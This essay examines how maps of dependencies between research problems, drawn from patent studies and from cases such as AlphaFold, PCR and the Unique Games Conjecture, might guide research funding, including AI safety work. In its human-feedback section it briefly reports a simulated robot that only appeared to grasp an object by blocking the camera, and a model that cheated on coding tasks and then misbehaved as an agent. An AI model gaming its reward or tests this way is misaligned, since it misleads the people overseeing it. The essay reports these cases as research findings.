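When the model used the actual future growth of a technology's neighbours, its average error was 28 percentage points smaller than the standard method's. Funders don't have that information, but without it the average error was still about 20 points smaller, enough to reduce a 60% error to 40%. Using the network made forecasts significantly better for 41% of technologies and significantly worse for 18%. This is good evidence that links between fields can improve forecasts, but any one link may be misleading.

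The model can also estimate whether a technology would gain more from research in other areas than from research in its own. Pichler and colleagues found five such technologies, including multipurpose hand tools and emergency protection for electrical circuits. All five relied heavily on the patent class for diagnosis, surgery and identification. Advances in surgical instruments may really lead to better hand tools, but one would want to read some of the patents before funding surgical research for that purpose.

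Patent networks change slowly. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr found that link strengths in one decade correlated above 0.9 with those in the next, and above 0.8 with those in the decade after that. A map of a mature technology may therefore stay useful for years. AI safety is much younger, and there is no reason to expect the same stability.

These studies provide less evidence about breakthroughs. Pichler and colleagues kept the list of technologies fixed, and acknowledge that this ignores new ones that emerge. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr leave open whether large leaps follow the same pattern as ordinary invention. The evidence is therefore strongest for steady progress in established fields, but solving a bottleneck problem would often require a single advance of an unfamiliar kind.

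### Dividing researchers across a network

Prediction alone does not settle where to put money. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, worked out the best way to divide a fixed number of researchers among fields when progress in one field makes researchers in others more productive. In their model, each field's share of researchers should be proportional to its entry in

β (I − δΩ)⁻¹ = β + δβΩ + δ²βΩ² + …

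Here β lists how much consumers benefit directly from each field, Ω is the table of links and I is the identity matrix. The series on the right is the same sum as in the four-problem graph. The first term is direct value, the second is the value that arrives through one link, and the third is the value that arrives through two. For measurement at δ = 1, those terms were 1, 3.80 and 0.75.

In their model, δ equals 1 / (1 + ρ/λ), where ρ is how fast society discounts the future and λ is how quickly new research adds to the knowledge that other fields can use. A ratio ρ/λ of 0.25 gives a δ of 0.8, and a ratio of 1.5 gives 0.4. Because δ depends only on this ratio, a patient funder in a field where results spread slowly may rank problems the same way as an impatient funder in a field where they spread quickly.

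A very impatient planner would fund fields in proportion to their direct value, while a perfectly patient one would consider only their centrality. A field is central if other central fields rely on it, much as PageRank ranks a paper higher when important papers cite it. Direct value doesn't matter to the patient planner because, in this model, knowledge can eventually flow from any field to any other and so never reaches an end point. In a graph of safety problems that ends in a few final goals, however, the value of those goals always matters.

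Liu and Ma estimated the links from over 36 million patents worldwide, which they sorted into 131 classes. To separate spillovers between fields from shared booms, they used tax changes that made research cheaper in some sectors than in others. A field's output responded to earlier research upstream, but not to earlier research downstream. Two studies with different methods have now found the same direction of influence, which is probably the best evidence that arrows between fields can represent causal effects.

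The estimated benefits of a better allocation are much less certain. They more than halved between the 2021 version and the June 2024 draft, although the basic argument hardly changed. The 2021 version estimated a gain of more than 19.6% just from matching the efficiency of Japan, which was the highest among the advanced economies but still short of the ideal. In the 2024 draft, the best allocation would be worth as much to Americans as 8% more consumption.

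Studies disagree about which fields are central. Medical science is among the most central classes in Liu and Ma's network, while Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr place drugs at the edge of theirs. The two studies divide technologies and measure centrality differently. A map of AI safety problems would be just as sensitive to whether it treated interpretability as one problem or six.

Liu and Ma argue that a country should devote less of its research to central fields if it receives much of its knowledge from abroad, because others will develop that knowledge anyway. By the same reasoning, a central problem deserves less of a safety funder's money if a large company is about to solve it and publish the answer.

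The model simplifies by combining knowledge from different fields through a geometric mean, which could bias a ranking. A geometric mean corresponds to θ = 0 on Jones's scale, but Jones's estimates for research were all below zero. If something similar holds between fields, the model underestimates how much one lagging input can hold back progress.

Strengthening a link can be an alternative to solving more problems upstream. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) analysed the text of 6.5 million American patents and found that, in the long run, the links between sectors influenced innovation as much as the inventiveness of a sector's neighbours did. Stronger links took longer to have an effect, but the effect lasted longer. For a safety funder, this might mean paying someone to document an interpretability tool and adapt it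 for oversight researchers, instead of paying for another tool. The patent text also contained information that citations often missed, so a map built only from citations will probably lack some dependencies.

### Maps of missing tools

*Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0* is an online database from Convergent Research, a US non-profit that sets up temporary teams to build tools and datasets for other scientists. It lists gaps in science, the capabilities that might fill them, and the people and projects already working on each capability. It covers 20 fields and draws on hundreds of conversations with scientists, engineers and founders of research organisations. Several entries concern AI safety, including AI tools for interpreting other AI systems, resistance to jailbreaks, hardware that enforces limits on AI, and AI systems whose models of the world people can audit.

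The map's links connect a gap to its possible solutions and to the groups pursuing them. The formula would also require links from one gap to another, a strength for each link, and an estimate of each gap's direct value. Convergent Research calls its database an illustrative tool, warns that it is neither comprehensive nor a "prioritized roadmap", and hopes to add information about urgency and impact later.

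The organisation does rank problems informally when it decides what to build. Marblestone (2025), in *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping*, advises funders to ask how many other problems they would help solve by solving one, and to care less about how novel the first problem is. To find such problems, he recommends workshops that mix experts frustrated by obstacles in their field with newcomers to it. The workshops do not aim for consensus, and a good roadmap may contain paths that no single participant fully believes in.

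This is a sensible way to find options nobody had considered. It is less suitable for estimating how strong the links are, because people in a workshop influence each other. It would be better to ask participants for those estimates separately, before they talk, and record how far they disagree.

Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, estimated that science is missing perhaps 100 to 200 foundational capabilities of the sort their organisation, Convergent Research, could build. Its projects typically cost $20–50 million each, so building all of them would cost roughly $2–10 billion. Convergent Research has secured a little over $300 million for ten projects, so it has to rank the candidates in some way.

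Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues concentrate on capabilities near the "trunk" of the technology tree, where many branches start. Their best example is their hunch that better infrastructure for mathematics would have a large effect. Early on, they identified Lean, a proof-checking program, as a useful platform, and it has since become central to AI-written proofs. The choice looks excellent now, but it is only one case, and they selected it themselves. We would need to see all their early hunches to know how often they were right.

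Their list also reflects what they can build, because they look for problems that a team of 10 to 30 people could solve in three to seven years and that universities and companies are badly placed to tackle. A problem that needs only one theorist would not qualify, even if many other problems depended on it.

### Maps of AI safety

The Foresight Institute, another non-profit, has a technology tree for what it calls secure multipolar AI, a future in which many AI systems with different owners cooperate safely. One person built the current version, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. The tree begins with five goals, such as privacy-preserving collaboration and well-aligned AI agents, and divides each into the technical capabilities it requires. Further branches lead to challenges and possible solutions. One challenge is that AI agents learning together may turn selfish, or keep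 switching between strategies, instead of settling into stable cooperation.

The tree also lists who is working on what, so it should help a newcomer or a funder find people and spot gaps. But starting from goals can hide a bottleneck. In a strict tree, every item sits on one branch, so a testing method that would help with three goals has to appear three times and looks minor each time. Anyone searching for bottlenecks should look for challenges that recur on several branches and merge them before adding up their value.

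An alignment researcher drew a simpler tree as a toy game, without basing it on data or claiming to. Players unlock technologies from left to right, and a technology unlocks faster if it has strong links to ones they already have. The aim is to reach a beneficial form of superintelligent AI before anyone reaches a dangerous one. Other players want profit, pure knowledge or simply the nearest form of superintelligence.

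In the game, unlike in the basic formula, a technology's value depends on what the other players will do with it, and some technologies do harm, so safety work can be dual-use. The formula can account for harm by giving a harmful technology a negative direct value. If interpretability in the four-problem graph also helped by 0.2 with a technology worth −10, its score at δ = 1 would fall from 3.5 to 1.5. Measurement would fall from 5.55 to 4.55 and lose first place, although nothing about measurement itself had changed.

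In 2026 another researcher made a more ambitious attempt to map alignment by restating about a dozen open problems as propositions that could be true or false. This forced some useful distinctions, such as splitting the problem of learning people's values into what the values are and whom they apply to. The researcher matched the propositions with existing research programmes in a table and drew a graph of which propositions depended on which others. The researcher also wrote many of the propositions in Lean with the help of an AI model.

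A reader who examined the code objected to the part about debate between AI systems. One theorem had an impressive name but proved little more than that a mistaken judge can reach a wrong verdict. The map's maker accepted much of the criticism and explained that most of the code's axioms, the statements it takes as given, were restatements of the problems, and so were unproved hypotheses that needed checking. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true.

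A logical dependency also doesn't settle the order in which people should work. The map's maker points this out, and mathematicians have long used the Riemann hypothesis without a proof. Following the method of the patent studies, researchers could test a map of this kind by fixing the arrows now, recording progress on each problem for several years, and checking whether problems downstream of an advance then progressed faster than the rest.

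The graph has already changed a good deal without any such test. The first version showed extrapolated volition as an apparent shortcut around five other problems. Extrapolated volition is the idea of having an AI system work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In August 2026, after comments from a few readers, the map's maker revised the graph and stopped treating extrapolated volition as a separate route. A funder who had applied the formula to the first version could have ranked it near the top because of arrows that the revision removed.

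## Were past enabling discoveries recognised in advance?

A dependency graph is only useful for setting priorities if people can tell which problems hold up others before anyone has solved them. Past cases are mixed. Biologists knew for half a century that they needed a way to predict the shapes of proteins. Hardly anyone was looking for the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying DNA that soon became indispensable. Japan's government spent ten years and over $400 million on what its planners took to be the bottleneck in computing, and ordinary computers overtook the result. Many results depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, but most of that work went ahead without a proof.

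For each case, we can ask whether anyone had identified the gap beforehand, who backed the work, what else had to exist, and how long the work took to prove useful. We can't use these four cases to estimate how often people recognise enabling discoveries in advance, because they were chosen for being well documented and unlike each other. Even if four cases were chosen at random and people had recognised two of them in advance, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and 93%. The details of each case are more useful, because they show what people got right and wrong.

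### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and may cost $100,000 or more. The problem of predicting the shape from the order was very well known. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, describe it as a central open question for more than half a century.

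The Protein Data Bank was one of two shared institutions that prepared the way. Structural biologists have deposited their results in this public archive since the early 1970s, and since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish. It holds about 130,000 unique protein structures, which would have cost about $13 billion to determine at $100,000 each.

The other institution is a contest called CASP, which computational biologists launched in 1994. Every two years, the organisers collect protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet released. Teams submit predictions, and the organisers score them against the real structures. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions, and the assessors regarded a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

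Until 2016 the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold2 learned from the structures in the archive and drew on the hundreds of millions of protein sequences that cheap DNA sequencing had made available. Comparing related proteins across many organisms shows which amino acids probably sit close together. The neural networks came largely from outside biology.

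AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures shocked the field. Biologists had long recognised the problem but had not foreseen that it was about to become solvable. A funder who judged tractability in 2016 from two decades of CASP scores would have had good reason to fund other work.

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold and 365,000 predicted structures. Hill and Stein compared research on proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which a prediction added little, with research on proteins that had none. Both groups had followed similar trends before the release. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. Papers about the unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which makes it more likely that AlphaFold caused the shift.

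One of these papers was about fertilisation. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish fertilisation requires a protein on the egg called Bouncer, but not how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold revealed the shape of a little-studied sperm protein, which led the team to suspect that this protein and two others formed a complex that binds to Bouncer. Experiments confirmed this.

As in the study of engineered mice, scientists may have switched subjects, so the percentages don't measure how much research increased overall. Only about 8% of the proteins already had structures, but each had 9 to 18 times as many papers as a protein without one. By a rough calculation, the extra work added between 6% and 14% to research on proteins if all of it was new, and nothing if it all came from switching. The real figure is probably in between.

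The effect on experimental work is similarly mixed. The number of experimental structures hardly changed, but laboratories began using predictions as a starting point for solving unfamiliar proteins. Google DeepMind (2025) cites a much larger effect, with AlphaFold's users submitting over 40% more novel structures. That estimate comes from a study by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group, which discloses that DeepMind supported the work. The study also found 218,000 articles that used elements of AlphaFold2 in their methods. Users may differ from non-users, and Hill and Stein mention evidence that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the program. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2, which also fits a change in what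 scientists study rather than how much.

Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on proteins whose structures had been newly predicted. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies often keep such work private. But besides a protein's structure, a drug developer has to know what it does and whether it matters in a disease, and biologists had written little about most of these proteins.

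### PCR

PCR makes billions of copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. Heat separates the two strands, and short pieces of DNA called primers attach on either side of the stretch. An enzyme, DNA polymerase, then extends each primer into a new strand. Every cycle doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles turn one copy into 2³⁰, or about a billion.

Kary Mullis thought of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) in 1983 while working at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company. In his Nobel lecture, *The Polymerase Chain Reaction*, Mullis (1993) recalled that there was "not a single unknown in the scheme". He had been designing a different experiment, to identify a single letter of DNA, and had not realised that that experiment would never work on human DNA. Biologists knew that having so little of the DNA they wanted was a nuisance, but Mullis found no record of anyone trying PCR, and his colleagues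 were unimpressed when he described it.

Kjell Kleppe, who worked in Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory, came close to PCR around 1971, when he described copying a piece of DNA with two primers. According to *Single-Cell Isolation and Gene Analysis*, the idea received little attention for about a decade. DuPont later argued in court that this work had anticipated PCR, but the patent office found the descriptions too vague and a jury upheld Cetus's patents.

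Primers were laborious to make in 1971, which may partly explain the delay. By the early 1980s Mullis had a machine that made them faster than the company's biologists could use them, and he liked the idea of using up the surplus. A dependency graph from 1971 would have needed an arrow from easily made primers to DNA copying, but few people would have thought to include it.

Cetus funded Mullis's work on PCR without much enthusiasm. Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan (2006), in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property*, recount that the company's president allowed work on a patent as long as it did not interfere with more important things. Scientists at the company's annual meeting in 1984 largely ignored Mullis's poster. Managers considered firing him, partly because of his erratic behaviour, but they gave him a year to concentrate on PCR and formed a team to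 develop it. *Nature* and then *Science* rejected his paper on the basic idea.

The early version of PCR was also awkward to use. Each round of heating destroyed the polymerase, so someone had to add more. The enzyme worked best at 37°C, and The Scientist's *A Not-So-Simple Idea* explains that primers often attached to the wrong places at that temperature. Anyone who had tried PCR could see that a heat-resistant polymerase would solve both problems. Within a few years of the original idea, Cetus had purified one from *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that lives in hot springs.

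Nobody had studied the bacterium for this purpose. Bates recounts in *Biotechnology sector materializes from Yellowstone hot springs* that the microbiologist Thomas Brock stopped at Yellowstone National Park on a long car trip in 1964, came across a ranger's talk beside a hot pool and wondered how anything could live there. He got a three-year grant from the US National Science Foundation to find out. He later told UW-Madison that he had wanted a simple system for studying microbial ecology, and "Everything fell out of that". Another group first isolated the enzyme in the 1970s as part of a master's project. According to *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology*, nobody foresaw how famous the enzyme would become.

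PCR proved useful soon after its components were combined. Cetus and its partner began selling a kit and a machine in November 1987, about four years after the idea in 1983 and 23 years after Brock's visit to Yellowstone. In 1991 alone, more than a thousand papers cited the original publications.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Companies lent staff to a central institute, ICOT.

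The planners expected intelligent programs to work by logical inference, deriving conclusions from stored facts and rules. They thought such programs would need machines that could make many inferences at once, and they clearly named the lack of these machines as a gap. The engineers therefore designed special parallel computers and programming languages based on logic. This was a bet on an enabling technology, since better inference machines were supposed to make many applications possible, from translation to expert advice.

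The engineers built the machines, but they could not compete commercially. Tick (1992) wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that one could criticise the project for naively trying to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors, which kept improving every year. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said in a New York Times story reproduced by San José State University that critics were now attacking the project because "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

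The diagnosis was wrong in two ways. Ordinary chips could replace the special hardware, and a much larger industry was improving them. More importantly, faster inference was not what AI lacked most. People still had to write the facts and rules by hand, and the later advances came mainly from neural networks that learn from data. The planners were right that parallel computing would matter. Today's AI systems depend on it, but they use it for the arithmetic of neural networks.

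The project's supporters considered it more successful. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Tick thought the most overlooked benefit was a generation of trained researchers, with unusually many doctorates and new contacts between companies, universities and foreign scientists. *Report on ICOT* also praised the training, but described high barriers to using the new programming methods in industry.

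These assessments need some discounting because the people best able to judge the technical work also had an interest in its continuing. Tick had worked at the institute, and Shapiro (1992) described the workshop at which the evaluators spoke as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against two ministry officials. One speaker after another from logic programming praised the project and urged the ministry to extend it. The benefits of training were probably real, but Japan could have trained researchers on almost any ambitious computing project, so these benefits are not evidence that the planners chose the right problem.

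### The Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, proposed a conjecture about problems with many constraints. In one such problem, every point in a network must receive one of k colours. Each link has a rule that, for any colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the rules from there, and trying another colour if they conflict.

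Khot conjectured that the problem stops being easy if even a few rules may have to be broken. More exactly, for any small number ε there is a number of colours k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from networks where no colouring obeys more than a share ε. "NP-hard" means, in practice, that computer scientists expect no fast method to work in every case. If ε is 1%, the task is to distinguish networks where at least 99% of the rules can be obeyed together from networks where at most 1% can, which sounds simple.

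Soon after Khot proposed the conjecture, researchers began proving results that follow if it is true, and they proved a large family of them. One concerns Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum number of links. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

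On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, with a version that the proof checker Lean had verified. The proof immediately turned results that had assumed the conjecture into theorems, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did in November for results that had assumed that hypothesis. But researchers had already derived the conjecture's consequences, and algorithm designers had long treated them as a reason not to look for better methods. The proof still had some value because many experts had suspected that the conjecture was false, and it removed that doubt.

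Researchers can assume a conjecture is true and build on it, or wait for a proof. Suppose they think it has a 60% chance of being true, and the work that depends on it would take 100 person-years. If they assume it, they can expect to waste at most 40 person-years, and less if some of their techniques would still be useful after a disproof. If they wait, they waste nothing but may delay all of the work, in this case by 24 years. Going ahead is usually sensible when a false assumption would only waste effort.

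The proof was also less necessary than the conditional results suggested. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She noted that the release also contained direct proofs for the main applications, including Max Cut, that do not rely on the conjecture. It would therefore have been a mistake to list the conjecture as a requirement for each application.

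Human researchers were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a mathematician at MIT, heard rumours of OpenAI's result on 11 September. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper proving a weaker version of the conjecture. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Minzer had spent seven years on related questions. The weaker result implies, for instance, that even if three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, it is NP-hard to find such a colouring with any larger fixed number of colours. We can't tell when people would have proved the full conjecture, but they were already proving other results without it.

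Most of the enabling value came from Khot's exact statement, which gave researchers something to assume. The proof's methods may still open up new work. According to Moshkovitz, the proof uses a strange code (a way of representing information with built-in redundancy) that researchers had not considered. If the code turns out to be useful elsewhere, its value will have little to do with the results people expected the proof to support.

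### Can anyone aim at a discovery?

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that setting an ambitious goal is a poor way to reach it. A distant goal requires many intermediate discoveries, which they call stepping stones, and these seldom resemble the goal. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes, for instance, were not trying to build computers. Someone who funds only work that looks like progress towards the goal will therefore reject the stepping stones and support dead ends. Stanley and Lehman recommend collecting new and interesting results without asking where they lead. They accept that planning works for modest goals, when the necessary steps are already in place.

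Their evidence comes partly from simulations of robots in mazes. When they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, the robots tended to get stuck in dead ends near it. When they selected the robots that ended up somewhere new, far more found the way out. The simulations show that this problem can occur, but they don't show how often it occurs in science, because a maze can be built to contain such dead ends.

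| Case | Had anyone named the gap? | Main backers | What else had to exist | Time to payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure prediction | Yes, about 50 years before | Structural biologists, then Google DeepMind | Archived structures, cheap sequencing, neural networks | 26 years from the first CASP to AlphaFold2 |
| PCR | Only as a general nuisance | Cetus, reluctantly | Cheap primers and a heat-resistant enzyme | About four years from idea to product |
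| Fifth Generation | Yes, but the wrong one | Japanese government and companies | Special hardware that could beat ordinary chips | No competitive machine after ten years |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Yes, in 2002 | University researchers, then OpenAI | For the conditional results, only an exact statement | Conditional results within a few years, a proof after 24 |

PCR fits the argument well. A funder in 1964 who wanted a way to copy DNA would not have paid someone to study life in hot springs. But planning did work for the last step, because Cetus knew exactly what kind of enzyme it wanted. The Fifth Generation project also fits, because faster inference looked like progress towards artificial intelligence but was mostly a detour.

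AlphaFold is harder to reconcile with the argument. Researchers chose an ambitious goal, measured their distance from it every two years and eventually reached it. Stanley and Lehman could reply that the goal had become modest by 2018, when the structures, the sequences and the neural networks were all available. That may well be true, but the argument is difficult to test if every success is taken to show that the goal was already close. A funder needs to know beforehand whether a goal is close, and the CASP scores did not indicate that this one was. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is also a problem for the argument, because it shows that a more powerful search method can suddenly bring a distant goal within reach. However, mathematics is a favourable case, since the goal is exact and a program can check the answer.

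Another reply is that people can plan infrastructure without knowing which discovery it will lead to. The biologists who set up the Protein Data Bank wanted to share structures, and could not have planned for AlphaFold. The archive was worth having anyway, so they did not need to predict its most famous use. Similarly, CASP's organisers fixed the goal and the scoring but let anyone try any method, which allowed a newcomer to enter and win. The Fifth Generation project did almost the opposite, committing early to logic programming while its goal of an intelligent computer remained vague.

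This reply is also subject to hindsight selection. Many archives never lead to a breakthrough like AlphaFold, and nobody has counted them. *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures* (Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego, 2025) notes that the wider effects of such shared data and computing resources remain poorly understood. The argument for building an archive is therefore strongest when its ordinary use already justifies most of the cost.

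Infrastructure can also preserve chance discoveries until someone needs them. Brock had deposited *Thermus aquaticus* in a biological resource centre, the American Type Culture Collection. When Cetus needed a heat-resistant enzyme some 15 years later, its scientists could order the bacterium instead of searching the hot springs.

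## Which results have enabled later work in AI safety?

Most of the discoveries that enabled later work in AI safety had modest aims. Reinforcement learning from human feedback lets developers train a model towards goals that people can recognise but cannot define. Models with deliberately planted flaws give researchers something to test detection methods on, and shared software makes the tests easier to repeat. The sparse autoencoder, the most ambitious attempt to remove a bottleneck, has done less well. Researchers designed it to separate concepts that seemed to be mixed together inside a model, but some of them now argue that the concepts were mostly not mixed together in the first place. Models' readable written reasoning has also been very useful, although safety researchers did not set out to build it and it is becoming less reliable.

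These five cases are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often safety results enable later work. Since nobody has used citations to find out which safety papers later work depended on, the evidence of use has to come from the later work itself.

| Result | What it made possible | Signs of use | Has its promise held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback training | Training for goals that nobody can write as a formula | A standard step in training chatbots | Yes, where people can judge the behaviour |
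| Sparse autoencoders | Browsing and adjusting concepts inside a model | Several companies trained them on large models | Only partly, and the need for them is in dispute |
| Models with planted flaws | Scoring detection methods against a known answer | Auditing games and tests of new tools | Yes for planted flaws, unclear for natural ones |
| Shared evaluation software | Rerunning and adapting other people's tests | Institutes and companies build on it | Yes, but it mainly saves time |
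| Readable reasoning | Seeing what a model plans as well as what it does | Companies rely on it in safety arguments | So far, but it is weakening |

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a high score. A programmer can easily write a score for chess, but not for a helpful answer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, used people's comparisons instead. A person watched two short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

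P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model scores clip A one point higher than clip B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The system then trained using the reward model, which could score far more clips than anyone could watch. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback took about five years to reach the public. OpenAI applied it to short texts in 2019, to summaries in 2020 and to following instructions in 2022. In the 2022 work, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

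Safety researchers have built on both reinforcement learning from human feedback and its failures. Some have replaced many of the human judges with AI models that follow written principles. Much of the research on scalable oversight addresses the method's main weakness, which is that the reward model learns what people approve of, whether or not they are right. This weakness was already visible in the 2017 work, when a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

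Human feedback training has worked best for behaviour that people can judge easily and that resembles what the model was trained on. In one later experiment, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. Human feedback training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent using software tools. The method also made chatbots much more useful, so it may have sped up progress in AI capabilities.

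Researchers had trained simpler systems from human preferences years before 2017, so someone would probably have extended the idea to large neural networks eventually. We can't say how much later than 2017 that would have happened.

### Why researchers built sparse autoencoders

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which combines its inputs and passes on a number. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study by Anthropic, explains that interpreting a network one neuron at a time looked impractical because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For example, a single neuron in an image model became active when a picture showed a cat's face, but also when it showed the front of a car. Another, in a small language model, reacted to Korean text as well as to web requests, dialogue in English and academic citations.

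The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simple example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 512 form 130,816. However, the combinations can interfere with each other. If a cat is sitting on a chair, all three neurons fire, and the network seems to have detected bread too. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts occur at once.

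If the superposition hypothesis was right, nobody could understand a network from its neurons without first separating the concepts that share them. Some researchers considered solving superposition necessary for understanding whole models, which made it one of the clearest examples of an explicitly identified bottleneck in AI safety.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to do the separating. It takes the list of activations x from one part of the model and turns it into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. It then tries to rebuild x from those features. Training minimises

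‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and no feature can be negative. The first term measures the error, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for a single concept, and in a model with 512 neurons they found one that seemed to stand for God.

In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in Claude Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model. According to the forum post *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, the features responded to the same idea in different languages and in images, and turning a feature up or down changed Claude's answers. Google DeepMind released hundreds of trained autoencoders for its open models. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an autoencoder on Meta's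 Llama 3 and used it to change the model's behaviour. According to *The Story So Far*, tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

Sparse autoencoders let researchers browse the concepts a model represents, including ones nobody had thought to look for. Previously, they had to think of a concept and then test whether the model represented it.

### How well they worked

Early on, Bushnaq (2024) raised doubts in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* about how much information the features lost. Replacing a model's activity at a single layer with the autoencoder's version usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers would require several replacements and might lose still more. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that it is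 difficult to convert the loss into computing power, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

Features also looked meaningful when they could not be. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that these autoencoders often scored about the same on common overall metrics as those trained on trained networks. Some features from trained networks did clearly reflect learning, but the scores did not reliably identify them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and the standard statistics of the time indicated that parts of its brain responded to human emotions. The paper recommends that interpretability researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

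In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported comparing two ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. One used detectors built from sparse autoencoder features. The other used linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples which direction in the model's activity goes with harmful intent. On unfamiliar prompts, a detector that used a few features did worse than the probes, which were nearly perfect. It should have done better if the features were the model's real concepts. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

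This was strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect something known when labelled examples are available. It was much weaker evidence about whether they can help discover unknown problems, because nobody can train a probe for a problem they haven't thought of.

### The case for reading neurons directly

The 2025 results did not overturn the original belief about neurons. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped persuade the field of that belief, challenged it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the circuit, or group of connected neurons, that introduced many researchers to superposition. In this circuit, an image model seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, apparently storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. The two published no other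 circuit of this kind, and Cammarata does not know of another.

The most persuasive evidence in the essay is an experiment on the same image model. When researchers first studied its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and could easily interpret 99–100% of them. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the retrained model should have shown it too. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

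For language models, the evidence is less definite. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, so positive and negative activations count separately. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. But the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job expanding to cover related text, but a stricter judge might count two. Cammarata also warns against relying heavily on the estimate.

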